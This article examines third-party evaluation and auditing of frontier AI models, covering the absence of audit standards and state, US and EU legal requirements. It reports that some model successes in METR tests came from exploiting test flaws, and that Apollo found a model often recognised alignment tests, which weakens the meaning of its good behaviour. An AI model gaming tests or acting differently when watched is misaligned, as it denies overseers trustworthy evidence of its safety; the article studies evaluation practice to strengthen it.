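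No current AI model would pass if held to aviation's safety standard, because nobody knows how to prove that a highly capable model is safe. Some people would welcome that. Anyone who wants companies to keep releasing models has to accept weaker evidence, and outside reviewers can't settle how much weaker, because that depends on how much risk society is willing to take.

### No agreed standard to audit against

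Financial auditors check a company's books against established accounting rules, while AI evaluators are still working out how to run and report their tests. Small choices in testing can change the result a great deal.

Two honest evaluators could publish very different figures for the same model if they run or check their tests differently. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after a human review found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. In hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, giving models ten times as many tokens to work with improved their performance by up to 59%, and they were still improving when the budget ran out.

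Even a clear test result can be hard to interpret. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when led to believe that high scores might stop its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, so the good behaviour may not carry over to real use.

OpenAI recommends that every report state which claim the test was meant to support, how the evaluators set it up, how much effort they allowed and how they checked for distortions. Similarly, *Audit Cards*, a 2025 paper, describes the lack of reporting standards as a barrier to transparency and suggests a standard summary of the context behind each audit. Transluce plans to document its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

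All of these would make reports easier to compare, but none defines how safe a model has to be. OpenAI's playbook also doesn't specify how third parties should test for misalignment, the tendency of a model to act against its developers' intentions. Misalignment is the main subject OpenAI has given Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, so they will have to develop the standard while they carry out the assessments.

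### What the law requires

Most outside review is still voluntary. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge gives the auditors no powers of their own.

State laws so far mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*.

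Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The value of those audits will depend on the standard the auditors use. If they judge each company by its own safety framework, they can catch a company that breaks its promises, but a company that keeps undemanding promises will pass.

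The European Commission has powers that private reviewers lack. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (2026).
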